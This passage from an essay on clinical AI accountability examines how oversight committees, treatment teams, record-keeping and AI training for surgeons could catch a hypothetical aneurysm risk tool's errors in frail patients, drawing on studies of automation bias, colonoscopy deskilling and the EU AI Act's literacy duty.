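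A committee also needs the power to withdraw a tool. *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) describes a plan for software that predicts how long patients will stay in hospital. Named clinicians could stop its use if it behaved abnormally or raised safety concerns. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the AI committee at the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis model in April 2020, after the Covid-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients and the model began raising false alarms.

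That is good evidence that a committee can act, but not that it would have caught the aneurysm tool's error. Staff complain about false alarms, but a risk score that is too low looks reassuring, so nobody has a reason to complain, and each death can be mistaken for bad luck. The committee would therefore have to look for the problem itself. There is also far more advice on how to set up such committees than evidence that they reduce harm to patients.

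A committee's approval can create a false sense of security if surgeons assume that the tool is accurate for every patient. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (2026) recommends that the committee specify which patients a tool is for and which uses are prohibited, and that each tool have a named clinical owner. Without an owner, a committee that meets every few months could spread responsibility as thinly among its members as a treatment meeting can.

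### Where each group could have stopped the aneurysm error

The oversight committee had the earliest chance to act. Before approving the tool, it could have asked the developer how many frail patients had been in the tests and how many of them had died. In the basic case, nobody had checked. On learning this, the committee could have banned the tool's use in frail patients or tested it on the hospital's past cases.

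That test would work only if the committee looked at frail patients separately, because the tool's errors cancel out in the overall total. If one patient in ten is frail, the committee would need about 500 past repairs to find 50 frail patients. Many hospitals would need years to perform that many, so their committees would have to pool results.

The treatment team could have caught the error later, at the meeting about this patient, even without knowing that the tool was faulty. That would have required somebody who had seen her or her records to say that she was too frail for a 3% risk to be believable, and a second opinion that put her risk above the 6% risk of watching. If the surgeon decided alone in clinic and never referred her to a meeting, this safeguard did not exist.

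The roles of the team and the committee differ between the variants. In the hospital variant, the committee should have suspended the tool or warned surgeons as soon as it learned of the failures. In the developer variant, local testing could have exposed the weakness that the company did not disclose, which is a strong reason not to rely on the company's documents. In the surgeon variant, a colleague at the meeting could have pointed to the printed warning that the surgeon ignored. Probably neither group would have helped the patient with the rare, hidden combination of conditions, because the team would have seen nothing unusual and the committee would have had too few similar cases.

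### What a team should record

A team improves accountability only if somebody can later find out who decided what, and why. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* calls the aim "reconstructability, not indiscriminate defensive documentation", so a short record is enough if it contains the right facts. For the aneurysm patient, an invented entry might read:

> The operating surgeon is the decision-maker. Before seeing the tool's estimate, the surgeon put the risk of death at 5%, the anaesthetist at 9% and the geriatrician at 14%. The tool (version 4.1), which has no input for frailty, estimated 3%. The team advised watching the aneurysm. The surgeon prefers repair and will explain both views to the patient.

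Naming the decision-maker gives the family someone to approach and makes it harder for each team member to assume that someone else is in charge. It does not make the surgeon answerable for the tool's design or the geriatrician's assessment, so the record should also list each participant's role.

Recording estimates before anyone sees the tool's output, as the Mainz board did with its decisions, keeps the estimates independent of the tool. If all three members had seen the tool's 3% before writing 3%, 4% and 4%, nobody could know whether they had reached similar estimates themselves or copied the tool.

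In the Newcastle case, a registrar recorded a risk of death of about 20% on the patient's consent form. The surgeon thought this too high, wrote 5–10% on a new form and tore up the old one to avoid confusion. The experts in court put the risk at 6–9%, so the surgeon's figure was reasonable. But the judge was troubled that the surgeon had destroyed a medical record, and noted that the earlier discussion might never have come to light without the registrar's statement. The surgeon could have crossed out the old form and kept it.

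*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* advises hospitals to keep their own record of which version of the tool is in use, even if the vendor supplies the updates. With that record, the oversight committee could trace every patient whose team had relied on a faulty version, which nobody could do from the treatment meeting's notes alone.

Members may hesitate to record dissent if they fear that a lawyer will read it out. Howard and colleagues argue that hiding dissent is riskier, because a patient who does not know the team disagreed has not given valid consent, and one who finds out after an injury is more likely to sue. The aneurysm patient would have had a better reason to question the operation if she had known a geriatrician put her risk of dying at 14%.

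## Whether training surgeons in AI helps

A surgeon trained to question the tool might have doubted the 3% figure without a geriatrician's help. In the colorectal survey by Kinross and colleagues, 88.5% of respondents agreed that clinicians should receive formal training in using AI safely.

### What the training should teach

Training proposals differ in their priorities. Kewalramani, Jawa and colleagues (2025), in *Position statement from the Society of University Surgeons*, include prompt engineering, or how to word requests to a language model, among the foundations. *Artificial Intelligence in Orthopaedic and Trauma Surgery Education* suggests teaching trainees some machine-learning theory, common sources of error, explanation methods and how to appraise an output. Prompt engineering may help a surgeon who asks a chatbot about a case, but it would not have helped with the aneurysm tool,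 which only gave a number.

Teaching surgeons to read a tool's test results would have been more useful. A teacher could show them the aneurysm tool's overall results, in which predicted and actual deaths matched, then ask what else they need to know. A surgeon who had learned to ask for the results in frail patients would have discovered either that the tool was wrong for them or that nobody had checked.

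Surgeons also need to recognise patients unlike those the developer used to build the tool. This is mostly a clinical skill. The aneurysm surgeon, for example, could see that the patient was frail. The AI-specific part is knowing that a tool may be badly wrong about such a patient and still display its estimate as usual.

Clinicians may not act on what they learn about AI, so some proposals have them practise disagreeing with it. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that clinicians assess the patient independently first, train in simulations where some AI recommendations are deliberately wrong, and pause when the output conflicts with what they find at the bedside. Vaishya and Vaish would test orthopaedic trainees on cases in which the AI and an expert disagree. They suggest that a trainee who rightly disagrees may be more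 competent than one who agrees without understanding why.

They also expect trainees to explain their own reasoning to the patient and to keep a portfolio showing whether and how AI changed their decisions. Trainees could practise the explanation with an actor who plays the aneurysm patient and asks whether the 3% applies to someone like her. A portfolio entry would pass if a colleague who had never met the surgeon could tell from it what the tool had estimated and why the surgeon had operated.

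### One course, and a survey of who has had any training

The American College of Surgeons' *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes an online course that opened in April 2023 and expired in April 2026. The College produced it with Duke University's surgery department for surgeons, trainees and managers. Three of its eight lessons applied machine learning to small bowel obstruction, thyroid nodules and breast cancer found on mammograms. The others covered how machine learning might serve patients, its value to the profession, automated analysis of surgical video, explainable AI and ethics. The course carried 4.5 education credits and cost $95 for the College's trainee members, $150 for its fellows and $250 for non-members.

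The course had modest objectives: participants would be able to outline the principles, summarise cases in which AI could improve care, and describe its opportunities and limitations. To claim credit, they had to review the materials and complete a course evaluation. The listed requirements did not include judging whether a prediction was right. That is reasonable for what the College called an introductory course, but a certificate from it would be little evidence that the aneurysm surgeon could have spotted the error.

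A summer school in Strasbourg, France, offers more practice to far fewer people. Its organisers chose 12 clinicians and 12 engineers from 75 applicants in 2022, according to *2nd Surgical Data Science Summer School, Strasbourg, France, July 17-21, 2023*. The participants worked on joint projects for five days, with hands-on coding and clinical experience. IQVIA's *Surgical Data Science Summer School* (2026) lists another edition for June 2026. Surgeons who have helped to build a model have probably seen one fail, which is useful preparation. However, no hospital could send all its surgeons to the school.

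A European survey suggests that most clinicians have had no training in AI. For *Artificial Intelligence Competencies and Educational Needs Among ERNICA Members*, Till, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) wrote to all 389 members of a network for rare congenital conditions. Of the 89 who replied, 49 were paediatric surgeons, and the rest included other specialists and four patient representatives.

| Question | Answer |
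|---|---|
| Understanding of AI, by their own rating | None 8%, basic 66%, intermediate 26%, advanced 0% |
| Any previous AI training, including self-study | 6% (five people) |
| Already use AI at work | 48% (43 people) |
| Want training adapted to their field | 91% |
| Main concerns | Reliability 80%, ethics 71%, loss of surgical skills 38% |

At least 38 of the 43 AI users had no training, since only five people had any. Only 23% of the members replied, and they were probably more interested in AI than the others, so the whole network may know less than these figures suggest. The survey shows that people want training, but it doesn't show what they can do without it. Till and colleagues would prefer an objective test of competence to self-ratings, but note that nobody has developed one yet.

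### Whether training changes decisions

Most evaluations of AI courses ask participants how they feel afterwards. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a three-day programme after which radiology trainees felt more confident in their knowledge, and 75% found the content applicable to their work. Cai (2026) reports that a pilot workshop for a new medical AI curriculum scored well on satisfaction and engagement and moderately on confidence. *Impact of an AI workshop on knowledge and attitudes toward AI* reports that only 41.5% of participants felt able to identify AI risks specific to their field after a workshop at a hernia surgery congress, though the workshop mainly concerned scientific publishing. Three participants rated their knowledge lower afterwards. They may have learned the most if they had discovered how much they didn't know, but a confidence survey would record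 only a decline.

A confident surgeon can still accept a wrong estimate. The best evidence on this comes from *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual references. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

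| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the second group's accuracy on those cases was about 62%, nearly 29 points lower than the first group's. The doctors could choose whether to use ChatGPT, and about 70% of each group did, according to NEJM Clinician.

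The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make these doctors safe from bad advice. It can't show that the training failed, because untrained doctors might have done even worse, or no worse, and the trial didn't include any. Its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), specified that all participants would complete the programme first.

The doctors in the trial also diagnosed invented patients on paper, and no operation followed, so the results may not carry over to surgery. A surgeon can examine the patient and often has days to decide, which should make errors easier to catch. But a risk score is harder to check than a chatbot's diagnosis, and a course cannot change that. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Newer models than ChatGPT-4o make fewer mistakes, but the researchers planted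 the mistakes in this trial, so it is still relevant to how doctors respond when one occurs.

The more encouraging evidence comes from outside medicine. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people managed a simulated industrial process with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the computer fail a few times in training checked its advice more thoroughly, though not thoroughly enough to remove the risk. In a flight-simulation experiment, *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000), training about automation bias made people less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the machine, but no better at noticing problems it had failed to report.

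These experiments are small and old, but they support having surgeons rehearse disagreement rather than attend lectures about algorithms. They also suggest that such training has limits. It might help a surgeon reject the incorrect 3% on the screen, but it would probably be less help to a team whose AI summary had left out the patient's two falls.

Ordinary clinical training may matter more than either. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology trainees at two levels judged written breast-imaging cases alongside an AI's risk estimates. The senior trainees' odds of automation bias were about a tenth of the juniors'. With only 20 participants, the true effect could be much smaller, and even very experienced readers often followed wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?* But it makes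 sense that people are less likely to follow a bad estimate if they can make a good one themselves.

A course full of AI failures could also make surgeons reject good advice along with bad. Medical Economics describes algorithm aversion, the tendency to override software even after learning that it is more accurate, and reports that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. A proper trial would therefore randomise surgeons to training or no training, show them correct and wrong outputs, and count how often they accept each. About 60 surgeons, each judging ten wrong outputs, would probably be enough to detect a fall in acceptance of wrong outputs from the 61% in the gallbladder experiment to 45%. No such trial of surgeons seems to exist. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), a pilot that combined a lecture on AI's limits with a chatbot exercise for second-year medical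 students, notes that there is little research on automation bias at that stage of training.

### Losing a skill, or never learning it

Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to develop it, because a tool does the work. If clinical skill is the best protection against a tool's errors, a tool that causes deskilling weakens that protection.

The most widely discussed evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had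 each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. This drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The study cannot show that AI caused the drop, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, had risen from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might miss more adenomas even if they had lost no skill. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill practised thousands of times.

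In the same study, when the doctors used AI in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also lower than the 28.4% they had found unaided before. Trials have generally found that such software raises detection, though. Either the doctors' own performance had fallen so far that AI could not make up for it, or something else had changed, such as the workload or the patients.

Vaishya and Vaish consider the colonoscopy results consistent with a loss of skill through disuse, but they worry more about trainees. They imagine a trainee planning treatment for a complex fracture near a joint. Traditionally, the trainee reads the scans, examines the patient and proposes a plan, which a senior surgeon then critiques. An experienced surgeon can treat the AI as a second opinion. But if the AI classifies the fracture and recommends a treatment before the trainee has formed an opinion,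 the trainee may become good at checking answers without learning to produce one.

This editorial offers no new data on trainees. The colonoscopy study doesn't provide any either, since its doctors were experts who might have lost a skill, not beginners who had never learned it. The argument is still persuasive for risk estimates. A surgeon learns to judge a frail patient's chances by making estimates and finding out what happens, and someone who always reads the number off a screen gets no practice. AI could also speed up this learning if trainees wrote down their own estimates first. After a hundred patients, the software could show them where they had been too hopeful.

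Vaishya and Vaish propose periodic "AI-off" exercises, in which trainees first assess a case alone. They then see the AI's recommendation, say what it added and where it might be wrong, and defend a final decision. The exercises are modelled on aviation, where the US regulator wants pilots to keep up their manual flying even though the autopilot usually flies the aircraft. Using past cases avoids withholding a helpful tool from a current patient.

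The colonoscopy study gives a reason to doubt that practice alone is enough. The Polish doctors performed 47% of their later colonoscopies without AI, far more unaided practice than any course would provide, yet their unaided results still got worse. If AI caused the drop, regular practice without it did not prevent the loss; otherwise, the study is not evidence of deskilling. In the AI-off exercise, trainees must also compare their answer with the AI's and justify the difference, which the Polish doctors may not have done. Training programmes could also keep the unaided estimates and compare them with patients' outcomes each year to see whether surgeons' judgment was getting worse.

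### The European duty on AI literacy

Hospitals in the European Union already have a legal duty to address AI training. Article 4 of the AI Act covers AI systems in general and has applied since February 2025, ahead of the high-risk rules on medical devices in 2028. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff.

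The duty is now weaker. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Commission had proposed abolishing it for companies and hospitals, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping a softer version. Since 27 July 2026, providers and deployers must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy, but they must take account of their staff's knowledge and experience, the setting, and the people on whom they will use the system. This last requirement is a reason to teach surgeons who use the aneurysm tool about frail patients specifically.

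The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. It warned in its 2025 *AI Literacy Questions and Answers*, written for the stricter version, that just asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough. An introductory online course would probably satisfy the current wording. A hospital could therefore comply fully without finding out whether its surgeons can recognise a wrong output.

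### Whether training moves the blame

Lawyers may use a training record against the surgeon it was meant to help. If the aneurysm surgeon had taken a course on the limits of AI, the developer's lawyers could argue that the surgeon knew such tools can fail and should have caught this failure. Training costs a company much less than testing its tool on frail patients, so a developer might prefer to fund courses. Surgeons would then be trained but still in Elish's crumple zone, taking the blame when the tool fails.

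The study by Qazi and colleagues is the best answer to those lawyers. The doctors in it had 20 hours of training and still did much worse when the advice contained errors, so having attended a course is poor evidence that a surgeon could have caught an error. We can fairly expect more of trained surgeons only on the steps that they were taught and had time to take. The aneurysm surgeon in the basic case would deserve more criticism if a course had taught them to ask about frailty. No course would have helped a surgeon detect the rare combination of conditions that had no outward sign.

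Defenders of training reply that it gives surgeons grounds to refuse a tool. This works surprisingly well when the company that developed the tool is withholding results. A trained surgeon would notice that the documentation has no results for frail patients, which an untrained surgeon would miss, and would have a reason to set the estimate aside without knowing what the company is hiding. The company would then have to publish the figures, lie about them or lose the surgeon as a user.

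But a surgeon can use those grounds only if the hospital accepts them. If the hospital discourages departures from the tool's estimate, the surgeon has a sound objection but little power to act on it. The surgeon should then put the objection in writing. If a frail patient later died, the hospital could not claim that it had received no warning, and it would find it much harder to blame the surgeon's training.
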